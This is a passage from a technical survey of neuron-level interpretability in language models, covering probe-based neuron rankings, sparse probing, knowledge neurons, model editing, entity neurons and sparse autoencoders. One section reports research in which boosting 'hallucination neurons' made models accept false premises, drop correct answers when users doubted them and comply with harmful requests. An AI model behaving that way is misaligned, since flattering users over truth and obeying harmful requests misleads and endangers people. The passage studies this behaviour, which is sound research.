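| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Detailed grammatical roles | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |

Predicting properties of words took fewer neurons than predicting sentence structure. In most models, the neurons for word properties were in lower layers and those for grammatical roles were in higher ones, but in BERT the neurons were spread over all layers. Interjections and the particle "to" needed few neurons in every model, while plural proper nouns needed many. XLNet's neurons were the most specialised, and in the other models the same neuron more often served several labels.

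The labels probably explain part of this pattern. A probe can recognise "to" or the twelve month names by identifying a handful of words, but a category with thousands of members needs a more general signal. The counts also depend on the accuracy required. When Durrani and colleagues accepted a loss of about two points, BERT needed 250 neurons instead of 400 for parts of speech, and 698 instead of 1,500 for grammatical roles.

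Torroba Hennigen and colleagues got much smaller numbers because they studied one attribute at a time, such as tense or case, in a single layer. Across 36 languages, about 35 of the 768 neurons in the last layer of multilingual BERT were enough to capture most of the information their probe could find. For fastText's vectors, about 10 were enough. Two BERT neurons largely separated English past from present tense. These figures are estimates from a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve, which they often don't. The estimated information also sometimes fell as neurons were added, even though adding neurons can't reduce the true amount.

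When a small set of neurons predicts a property, other neurons may carry it too. Dalvi and colleagues ranked the translation network's neurons for English parts of speech, then trained new probes on only the top or bottom tenth. The top tenth gave 89.1% accuracy and the bottom tenth 80.6%, compared with 93.5% for all neurons. So the neurons ranked least informative still held most of what a probe needs. Even the top tenth did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag, which scored 91.6%.

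The ranking also made little difference for grammatical roles in BERT. Durrani and colleagues zeroed all but the top 20% of neurons in the probe's input, without retraining the probe, and its accuracy was 75.1%. When they kept a random 20% instead, its accuracy was 71.1%. For parts of speech, accuracy was 90.2% with the top 20% and 28.5% with a random 20%, which is much clearer evidence that the information is concentrated in the top-ranked neurons.

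A ranking can show that a group of neurons is enough for a probe to recover a property. To show that the property is found only in those neurons, a researcher would also have to show that probes fail on the rest.

### A good probe with a bad ranking

Researchers usually check a ranking by giving a probe the top 10, 50 or 100 neurons and measuring its accuracy. The first pitfall Antverg and Belinkov describe is that this score mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. The problem is worse when the same probe produces the ranking and tests it.

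They separated the two in multilingual BERT, using nine languages, 13 attributes such as gender, case and tense, and layers 2, 7 and 12. Not every language marks every attribute, which left 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer. For each configuration, they produced the three rankings, reversed each one to get an intentionally bad ranking, and added a random order. They tested all seven orders with a linear and a Gaussian probe, on up to 150 neurons.

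In almost half of the configurations the results were as one would hope, and every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the others, the choice of probe mattered more than the ranking, in one of two ways:

- The Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe did with its own best neurons. This was typical of part-of-speech tagging.
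- The Gaussian probe's accuracy stalled or fell as it received more neurons, sometimes to below the score for always guessing the most common value. Here the linear probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe did with its own.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute the first outcome to memorisation. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe had lower selectivity than the linear one in all configurations, and many words in part-of-speech data are pronouns, determiners and other words that a probe can memorise. They attribute the second outcome to neurons whose activations don't follow a bell curve, which the Gaussian probe models badly.

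To compare the rankings fairly, they used the same probe for each. With few neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with larger sets its own ranking was better. The Gaussian method, which selects neurons greedily, seems to be good at finding a few very informative neurons but poor at ordering the rest. Probeless usually came third, but it was the most consistent across languages. Its top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, whereas two random selections would share about 13.

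### Neurons that the model uses

Their second pitfall is that a ranking based on labels does not reflect the model's output. Elazar and colleagues had used amnesic probing to show that BERT does not always use the information a probe can find, and the same may be true of single neurons. Dalvi and colleagues found signs of this in their translation network. Removing neurons in order of their importance for parts of speech hurt translation less than removing them in order of how closely their activations matched those of a neuron in another network trained on the same task. Removing the top 50 neurons in the second ranking, 2.5% of the total, lowered the translation score (BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100) by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point.

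Antverg and Belinkov tested all three rankings in English, French and Spanish by changing neurons in the model and checking its word predictions, with the word to be predicted included in the input. In most configurations, they could set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. The errors that appeared were mostly common words such as "and", or stray punctuation.

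Shifting the neurons towards another value of the property worked much better. To turn present into past, they changed each chosen neuron by

α × (its average on past-tense words − its average on present-tense words)

with α falling from 8 for the top neuron to 0 for the lowest. They then counted how often the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". A switch to "prepared" would count as an error of the wrong kind. The table gives the share of such changes for layer 12, at the point where shifting more neurons no longer helped, and how many neurons that took.

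| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 neurons | 41%, 120 neurons | 46%, 30 neurons |
| English number | 11%, 130 neurons | 4%, 60 neurons | 17%, 110 neurons |
| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 neurons | 16%, 110 neurons | 35%, 60 neurons |
| French number | 7%, 110 neurons | 11%, 150 neurons | 33%, 120 neurons |

In most configurations, Probeless produced more of the intended changes with fewer neurons, although it had usually performed worst in the probing tests. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small sets of neurons in those tests, was usually the weakest at producing these changes. Probeless also caused more unintended errors. When Antverg and Belinkov shifted its top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of predictions were wrong, and 37% were wrong in the intended way.

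The test favours Probeless more than it seems to, because the size of each shift depends on the difference between class averages, which is also how Probeless ranks neurons. Shifting its top neurons therefore moves the vector furthest, whether or not the model relies on them more than on others. Probeless may also benefit from selecting redundant neurons, because an intervention has to change every copy of a signal to override it, while a probe needs to read only one. Shifts of up to eight times the average difference also push neurons well outside their normal range, where a change in the output may not reflect what the model ordinarily does, as with the plural feature in Pythia-70m.

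Probeless's advantage was also smaller in XLM-R, another multilingual model, where the linear ranking did about as well. For English tense in layer 12, the linear ranking changed 35% of predictions as intended and Probeless changed 19%, each using 50 neurons. In three models trained on single languages, Probeless was again ahead in most tests. The best-supported finding is the general one that ranking neurons by probing accuracy gives a different order from ranking them by their effect on the output.

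### Do the methods agree?

No one has a list of the right neurons to check a ranking against, so *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compares ranking methods with one another. It first shows that probe accuracy does little to distinguish them. On BERT, a linear probe separating words with a given part of speech from an equal number of other words reached 92% accuracy with 100 random neurons, and 95% to 98% when four of the ranking methods each chose the 100 neurons.

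They then scored six methods from 0 to 1 by how much each one's top neurons overlapped with a pooled ranking from the others. On BERT, Probeless scored 0.53, the elastic net 0.51, a probe with only the L1 penalty 0.47, a method that measures how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the property 0.37, a probe with only the L2 penalty 0.36, and the Gaussian method 0.17. Random lists scored 0.02. Probeless and the elastic net shared up to 66% of their top neurons, though only the elastic net trains a probe. Probeless had the highest score, but the methods often disagreed, and its average overlap with each of the others was only 0.27.

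Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be the right ones. They also concede that a group of similar methods could dominate the vote, and that a method that found a different but equally valid set would score badly. Methods can also share a bias. In the example with two correlated neurons, the L1 penalty, the L2 penalty and Probeless all put neuron 2 first, only because its activations were larger. Agreement between methods also gives no evidence that the model uses the neurons.

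### Sparse probing

Instead of ranking every neuron, a researcher can limit how many the probe may use. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights, and with k = 1 it finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues trained such probes for more than 100 properties of text, using seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. In early layers, many properties needed a combination of several neurons, each of which also helped represent other properties. In middle layers, some single neurons seemed dedicated to a broad property of the context. The accuracy lost as k shrinks measures how concentrated a property is in a few neurons, but only as far as a linear probe can detect it.

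### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe to look for neurons (hidden units of the MLP blocks) that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They asked six models, from Gemma-3-4B to Llama-3.3-70B, each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly.

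For each neuron they measured its share of the MLP block's output at each token:

contribution = length of the vector that the neuron adds / length of the block's whole output vector

Gao and colleagues measured a neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it adds divided by the length of the whole output. If a neuron adds (1, 2) and the whole output is (1, 3), its contribution is √5 / √10, or about 0.71. They averaged this over the answer tokens, and separately over the remaining tokens. They then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to separate the answer tokens of wrong answers from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.

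The probes used at most 0.35 of every thousand neurons, and the one for Llama-3.1-8B used 0.02 per thousand, or about ten neurons. On new trivia questions, the probe for Gemma-3-27B identified hallucinations with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for a probe on the same number of random neurons. The figures were 72.0% and 61.8% on biomedical questions, and 95.9% and 58.2% on questions about things that don't exist. The H-neuron probe did worse than the random one only for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where it scored 43.1% and the random one scored 50.6%.

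Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the models answered. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, give up a right answer when a user doubted it, follow false information in the prompt, and comply with harmful requests. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. However, some models became less compliant at intermediate factors. One of the four tests is also hard to interpret, since a model that answers from false text in its prompt may simply be following instructions.

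Two later studies limit what these results show about location. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six kinds of questions, including legal, financial, moral and code-vulnerability questions. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of question they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, where 0.5 is chance. The probes of Gao and colleagues may have transferred better because trivia and biomedical questions both ask for facts.

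*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that small sets of neurons predict hallucinations, and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But the L1 penalty kept only some neurons from groups of correlated ones, as in the two-neuron example, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The H-neurons are therefore a usable sample of a larger group, and another run of the same procedure could have selected different members.

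Gao and colleagues also tested whether the H-neurons originate in pretraining or in the later fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions. They took the probes they had trained on the fine-tuned models and applied them, without retraining, to the corresponding base models, the versions from before fine-tuning. They measured AUROC because fine-tuning shifts the general level of activations, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. The probes scored above chance for all six models on all three sets of questions, and above 0.86 for the two Mistral models on trivia. Fine-tuning had also changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of most other neurons.

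This is good evidence that fine-tuning did not create the signal. It is weaker evidence that the neurons already promoted over-compliance in the base models, because the transfer test only measured their activations without changing them. The small change in the neurons' own weights doesn't establish this either, since their inputs come from earlier layers that fine-tuning also adjusts. Finding out when in pretraining the signal appeared would require comparing checkpoints.

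## Whether single neurons store facts

H-neurons help predict that an answer will be wrong, but no one claims that they contain the missing fact. Other researchers have made the bolder claim that a handful of hidden units in MLP blocks can hold one particular fact, such as the capital of Ireland.

### MLP blocks as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compared an MLP block to a memory that pairs keys with values. Each hidden unit i has a key kᵢ, the weights it applies to the incoming vector x, and a value vᵢ, the vector it adds to the output. Leaving out constant terms, the block computes

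output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where f is the nonlinear function and f(x · kᵢ) is the unit's activation. In the toy layer that processed "keys", the first unit has the key (1, 1) and the value (0, 1), and the third has the key (0, −2) and the value (0.5, 1). A lookup table would return a single entry, whereas an MLP block adds up the values of all its active units.

To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 units in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each unit they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. Every unit had at least one pattern, and the average was 3.6. In lower layers the sentence beginnings often just shared a last word, such as "substitutes". In upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. But the examples all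 came from one collection of texts. In BERT, the top-activating examples for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons, and the researchers did not make that comparison for this model.

They then converted each value into a ranking of next words, using the model's own word-scoring step, and checked whether its top word was the one that followed the unit's top example. These words almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, and matched for up to 3.5% of units in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing, but more than 96% of units still did not match. A typical input also activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 units. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top word was not the top word of any single unit.

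These results are consistent with a memory for text patterns that combines hundreds of units at a time. They are much weaker evidence that a single unit stores a single fact. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the units behind individual facts in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 hidden units. They wrote each fact as a sentence with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron's contribution to the right answer. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal activation at the blank, and P(a) the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets the neuron to a. With P′ for the slope of P, the score is

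Attr = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

This method is called integrated gradients. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral by averaging the slope at 20 evenly spaced points between 0 and w̄. Suppose P(a) = 0.3 + 0.05a² and w̄ = 2, so the right answer has a probability of 0.5 with the neuron active and 0.3 with it set to 0. Multiplying w̄ by the slope at a = 2 would credit the neuron with 0.4. The 20-point average gives 0.21, close to the true difference of 0.2.

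If only this neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero. The score therefore measures the neuron's influence on the answer, and a neuron that contributes "Dublin" could get the same score as one that only favours place names.

Dai and colleagues tried to filter out neurons of the more general kind by comparing different wordings of a fact:

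1. They took about nine sentence templates for each relation, such as "[X] is a member of [Y]" and "[X] belongs to the organization of [Y]".
2. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score.
3. They kept only neurons that passed this test for more than 70% of the wordings, then moved the 70% up or down until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five.

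They ended up with an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Because of the last step, this figure mostly reflects their target, so it is not evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a 29% fall would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen by raw activation made almost no difference. The zeroing test is partly circular, since the score already measures what zeroing a neuron does. Better evidence comes from new sentences collected from the web. The neurons averaged an activation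 of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only its subject. Among sentences mentioning both Ireland and Dublin, those calling Dublin the capital activated the neurons for that fact the most.

### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the procedure to a rule of grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which BERT has to choose between "those" and "that". They searched separately for each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun, using 1,000 sentences for each. One neuron appeared in 93% of the searches for "this" and 75% of those for "that", but in none for plural determiners. Another appeared in every search for "these" and "those", but in none for singular determiners.

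Searches for grammar and for facts found similar numbers of neurons, in BERT's top layers in both cases. Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which the researchers had not used to find it. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to precede plural nouns but can precede singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words usually occur together.

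Changing these neurons seldom changed BERT's choice of determiner. In the four tests Niu and colleagues report, its accuracy started at 97% to 100% and fell by 2.0 to 5.2 points. For facts, they cite another group's evaluation, in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" argues that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" and that these don't amount to knowledge. Its experiments show that the method for finding these neurons isn't specific to facts, and that a few neurons don't decide the answer alone. Whether the patterns amount to knowledge depends on how knowledge is defined. A link between "Ireland", "capital" and "Dublin" is also a pattern of words that occur together, and a model that has learned it can name Ireland's capital.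 In the experiments on grammar, BERT may also have favoured the right determiner by such a wide margin that even a large drop in that word's probability would not have changed the choice.

### Influence without storage

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tested the method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers and 124 million weights. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh selected the 20 of the layer's 3,072 neurons with the highest attribution. If these neurons stored the facts, the top 20 should have differed between prompts about Paris and Jupiter. Instead, eight neurons were each in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts.

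Zeroing the selected neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh attributes this to the neurons pushing the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "in". On this account, attention has already written the right answer to the residual stream, which carries it to the last layer, so the answer becomes more likely when the neurons are zeroed. Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs, which strongly affect where drivers go without containing any destination.

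The paraphrase filter would not necessarily remove neurons that score highly for every prompt, because they also score highly for every wording of one fact. But Dai and colleagues found that facts about different relations share almost no knowledge neurons in BERT, so BERT's knowledge neurons can't all be this general.

The rise in probability is also hard to reconcile with the formula, under which zeroing a single neuron with a positive score lowers the probability of the right answer. Either the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues' threshold would have excluded, or zeroing 20 neurons together has a different effect from zeroing each one separately.

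The experiment covers 20 prompts and only the last layer of one small model. That layer is an unlikely place to find facts. Balogh cites earlier work in which MLP blocks in the middle layers made the right answer more likely, and suggests that by the last layer the model has mostly settled on its candidates. Copying the selected neurons' activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another never transferred the capital, but Balogh tried this on only five pairs. Balogh acknowledges that it remains open whether the knowledge neurons in BERT store facts.

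To show that a neuron stores a fact, a researcher must show that the fact enters the computation at that neuron. If the vector entering the MLP block already carries the answer "Dublin", a neuron in that block may strengthen or weaken the answer, but the knowledge comes from somewhere else.

### What model editing shows about location

Another kind of evidence comes from model editing, in which researchers change some weights to replace one fact with another. Dai and colleagues edited the values of about four knowledge neurons per fact, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new one's. BERT then gave the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the chosen neurons are good places to write a new answer, but not that they stored the old one.

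Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where a fact seems to lie. They studied ROME, an editing method that changes the second matrix of a single MLP block, and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. ROME's designers had used a technique called causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", causal tracing works as follows:

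1. Run the model normally and record the probability of "Seattle", here 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which reduces the probability to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original MLP outputs at one position in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Divide the probability regained by the probability lost. If restoring the outputs brings "Seattle" back to 0.462, the tracing effect is 0.5.

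Hase and colleagues found little relation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of ROME edits there. If a large tracing effect marked the place where a fact is stored, ROME should work best at that place. Across 652 facts that GPT-J knew, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

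ROME's edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the maximum possible change on average, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

Editing works well in layers 4 to 9, but many facts seemed to lie outside those layers. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the model's answer, but not where the fact was originally stored.

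Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" instead of "Ottawa". When prompted with "Ottawa", the edited model still continued that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit made the model name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain". The edits changed what follows a particular phrase, while other weights or paths still supported the original fact.

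### Neurons for people and places

The strongest recent evidence for single neurons concerns the subjects of facts. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to a particular person, place or other named thing. They gave models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and measured activations at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they converted each activation to z, its distance from the neuron's average on 399 general prompts, in standard deviations. They ranked neurons by

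S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both statistics run over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18, the same as one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The score therefore rewards both a strong response and a steady one.

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top-ranked neurons for 200 well-known entities were in the first six of 28 layers. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123 on a normalised scale, but left its recall of facts about Donald Trump at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind.

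Yona and colleagues also tried to restore knowledge with a single neuron. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to the average for all entities, and then activated the missing entity's neuron. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five predictions normally included the right answer. The right answer returned to the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron.

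Both figures come from strong interventions. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution, a bigger change than removing it. For the restoration test, the researchers tried nine strengths between 1 and 200 and used the one that worked best for each entity, which they acknowledge may make the result look better. The effects were also much weaker and less consistent in models from other families, including Llama and Mistral.

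Most of the neurons seem to represent more than a single spelling. The method mostly found one neuron for misspellings of "Barack Obama" and another for the name of Paris in several languages. But it also assigned one neuron to both "Japan" and "Empire of Japan", and another to both "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". Since the method reads activations at the last token of a name, these neurons may be responding to the last word.

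Even a true entity cell could not hold all of the model's information about Obama, because it adds a multiple of the same value vector whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace. Later parts of the model have to use the question to select the right fact. Yona and colleagues therefore describe entity cells as access points to facts that the model stores in a more distributed way.

### One fact in several question formats

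If a model stored each fact in one place, it should be able to use the fact for any kind of question it understands. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested this in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* on 105 training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. They chose 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians, and asked about each in six formats. The model had to complete a sentence, fill in a blank, answer an open question, pick the right answer from four, pick the wrong answer from two, or judge a statement true or false.

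They counted a fact as known in a format once the probability of the right answer, averaged over ten wordings and adjusted for chance, exceeded 0.6. They counted a format as learned once the model knew a quarter of the facts in it. Suppose a model can complete "The capital of France is" from step 112,000 and has learned the multiple-choice format by step 98,000. If both formats draw on one store, the model should be able to pick Paris from four cities by step 112,000. In general, the prediction is

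E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format))

where E is the first checkpoint at which the model knows the fact, or has learned the format.

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format on which it could be tested, and for 50.3% in a version of the model with 32 billion weights. Raising or lowering the 0.6 threshold left the smaller model's failure rate at around 50%, but raising it to 0.8 reduced the larger model's to 33.5%.

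These failures show that knowing a fact in one format doesn't guarantee knowing it in another. They are weaker evidence that the model keeps separate copies, because formats differ in how much knowledge they require. A faint association between France and Paris might be enough to pick Paris from a list, but too weak to produce it unaided. Consistent with this, facts that the model first knew in an open-ended format appeared on time in other formats 40% to 90% of the time. Facts it first knew in a format with fixed choices did so 3% to 42% of the time, excluding true-or-false questions as the target format. Elhelo and colleagues also attribute this difference to the lower demands of choosing between answers.

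They also tested whether the log-probability of a right answer is the sum of one term for the fact and another for the format, as they would expect from a shared store. It was not at any checkpoint, and in the final model the interaction between fact and format explained 23% of the variation. But a shared store could produce the same kind of interaction if each format passed the stored information through a different nonlinear step.

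To look for separate copies directly, Elhelo and colleagues searched the finished OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models for components (hidden units and attention heads) that support one fact in one format. For each such pair, they trained a mask, a list of on-or-off switches for all the components, to minimise

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + β × sparsity

The sparsity term, weighted by β, favours selecting few components. The other terms correspond to the tests in the table, which the researchers ran on wordings they had not used to train the masks. The results are for OLMo-2-7B on facts about countries' official languages.

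| Test | Intervention | If the components support only this fact in this format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Set the selected components to zero | The model stops answering correctly | Accuracy fell by 29% to 89%, depending on the format |
| Sufficiency | Replace the country's name with a placeholder, then copy in the components' activations from the intact question | The model answers correctly again | 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy returned |
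| Specificity | Do the same while asking about other facts in this format, or this fact in other formats | Little changes | Zeroing changed accuracy by at most 8%, and copying restored little |

The researchers had required that the masks for different formats not overlap. When they dropped this requirement, the hidden units selected for the same fact in two formats still overlapped by only 0.05 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1.

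Elhelo and colleagues argue that these results rule out a shared store with a separate reading mechanism for each format. Zeroing the store would harm the fact in every format, and zeroing a reading mechanism would harm every fact in its format, but zeroing the components they found did neither. However, the specificity term penalised any component whose removal harmed the same fact in other formats, so the search would tend to avoid a shared store even if one existed. The masks show that the model has some components specific to a fact and a format, but other components could still serve several formats. The researchers acknowledge that parts of the model outside the masks may contribute. They also leave open whether the separation reflects how the training text presented each fact, which controlled training on invented facts could test.

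They then let the models reason in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing a format's own components cut accuracy at naming landmarks' countries by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. For each fact, they also zeroed whichever other format's components did the most harm. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, and by 11% to 31% with reasoning. Written reasoning seems to use components that support several formats, so the model could often still recall a fact after losing the components it used to answer directly.

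## Neurons or learned features as the unit of analysis

Elhelo and colleagues switched off hidden units to see which facts a model lost. Such a test is easiest to interpret if a hidden unit is a meaningful part of the computation, and the main objection to neuron-level analysis is that it may not be. A concept could instead correspond to a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons, and each neuron could contribute to many directions. That would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Researchers who hold this view usually train a second network to find the directions, which they call features, and study those rather than neurons.

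### More features than neurons

The usual explanation, superposition, comes from Elhage and colleagues (2022), who proposed that a model can learn more features than a layer has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature's direction has to overlap with at least one of the others.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features: French text, dates and football. It could place their directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer can then read a feature by taking the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and replacing a negative result with zero.

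| Features present | Activations of the two neurons | Readings for French, dates, football |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Dates | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Football | −0.5, −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French text and dates | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Neither neuron represents a single feature. The first is positive for French text and negative for both dates and football. The reading is still exact when only one feature is present, but when two are present, each reads at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, that share is 57%.

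Superposition is less of a problem for probes than for rankings of single neurons. A linear probe for dates can learn the weights (−0.5, 0.87), because its weights can point in any direction, while a ranking can only identify the first neuron or the second.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without any labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a network with one hidden layer that copies an activation vector x from its input to its output:

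c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The list c holds the activity of each feature, and x̂ rebuilds the vector by adding up the rows in proportion to those activities. M usually has more rows than x has numbers, so there are more features than dimensions. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

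loss = |x − x̂|² + α Σ c

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the activities, and α sets its strength.

In the example, suppose a text contains a date, so that x = (−0.5, 0.87), and α is 0.1. An autoencoder with the three true directions needs only the second one, with an activity of 1, so its loss is 0.1. An autoencoder whose directions run along the two neurons needs activities of 0.5 and 0.87 to rebuild the same vector, so its loss is 0.137. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the true directions. It also means that this kind of autoencoder tends to understate how strongly a feature is present. For example, lowering the activity from 1 to 0.95 makes the reconstruction a little too short but reduces the loss to 0.0975.

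Cunningham and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They scored descriptions of the learned features with the procedure Bills and colleagues used for neurons. In early layers, the features scored well above the stream's own coordinates, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. This advantage shrank with depth and had nearly disappeared by the last layer. Scores also varied a lot between features. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

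One of the clearest learned features fired mostly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. But the main comparison was with coordinates of the residual stream. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to match concepts, so the comparison provides little evidence about hidden units.

### What learned features cost

An autoencoder's output only approximates the original vector. Cunningham and colleagues patched feature activities from one sentence into a second that differed in a name. With dictionaries trained under a stronger sparsity penalty, they could not bring the model's predictions as close to those for the first sentence, however many features they patched, because patching changes only what the dictionary captures and the rest of the vector still comes from the second sentence.

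In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a state-of-the-art autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate extrapolates from the general relation between compute and loss, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that finding the right curve for a given model is quite hard. Autoencoders may have improved since then, but tracing a computation through several layers means inserting several autoencoders, and their errors can add up.

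Arora and colleagues list feature splitting and feature absorption as further faults. Splitting spreads a concept over several narrower features. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found one apostrophe feature for words like "I'll" and another for words like "don't". How finely a dictionary splits a concept depends partly on how many features the researcher chooses to include.

Absorption leaves a broad feature inactive on some of the inputs it seems to cover. Suppose the vector for "don't" is the sum of a general apostrophe direction and a direction specific to "don't", both of length 1 and at right angles. Using a separate feature for each direction adds 2α to the penalty, while a single feature along the combined direction rebuilds the vector equally well and adds only 1.41α. If the autoencoder computes feature activations with different weights from those it uses to rebuild the vector,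 training can therefore produce a "don't" feature that represents both directions and a general apostrophe feature that is inactive on "don't". The label "apostrophes" would then be accurate for the second feature almost everywhere except on "don't", which is a very common word.

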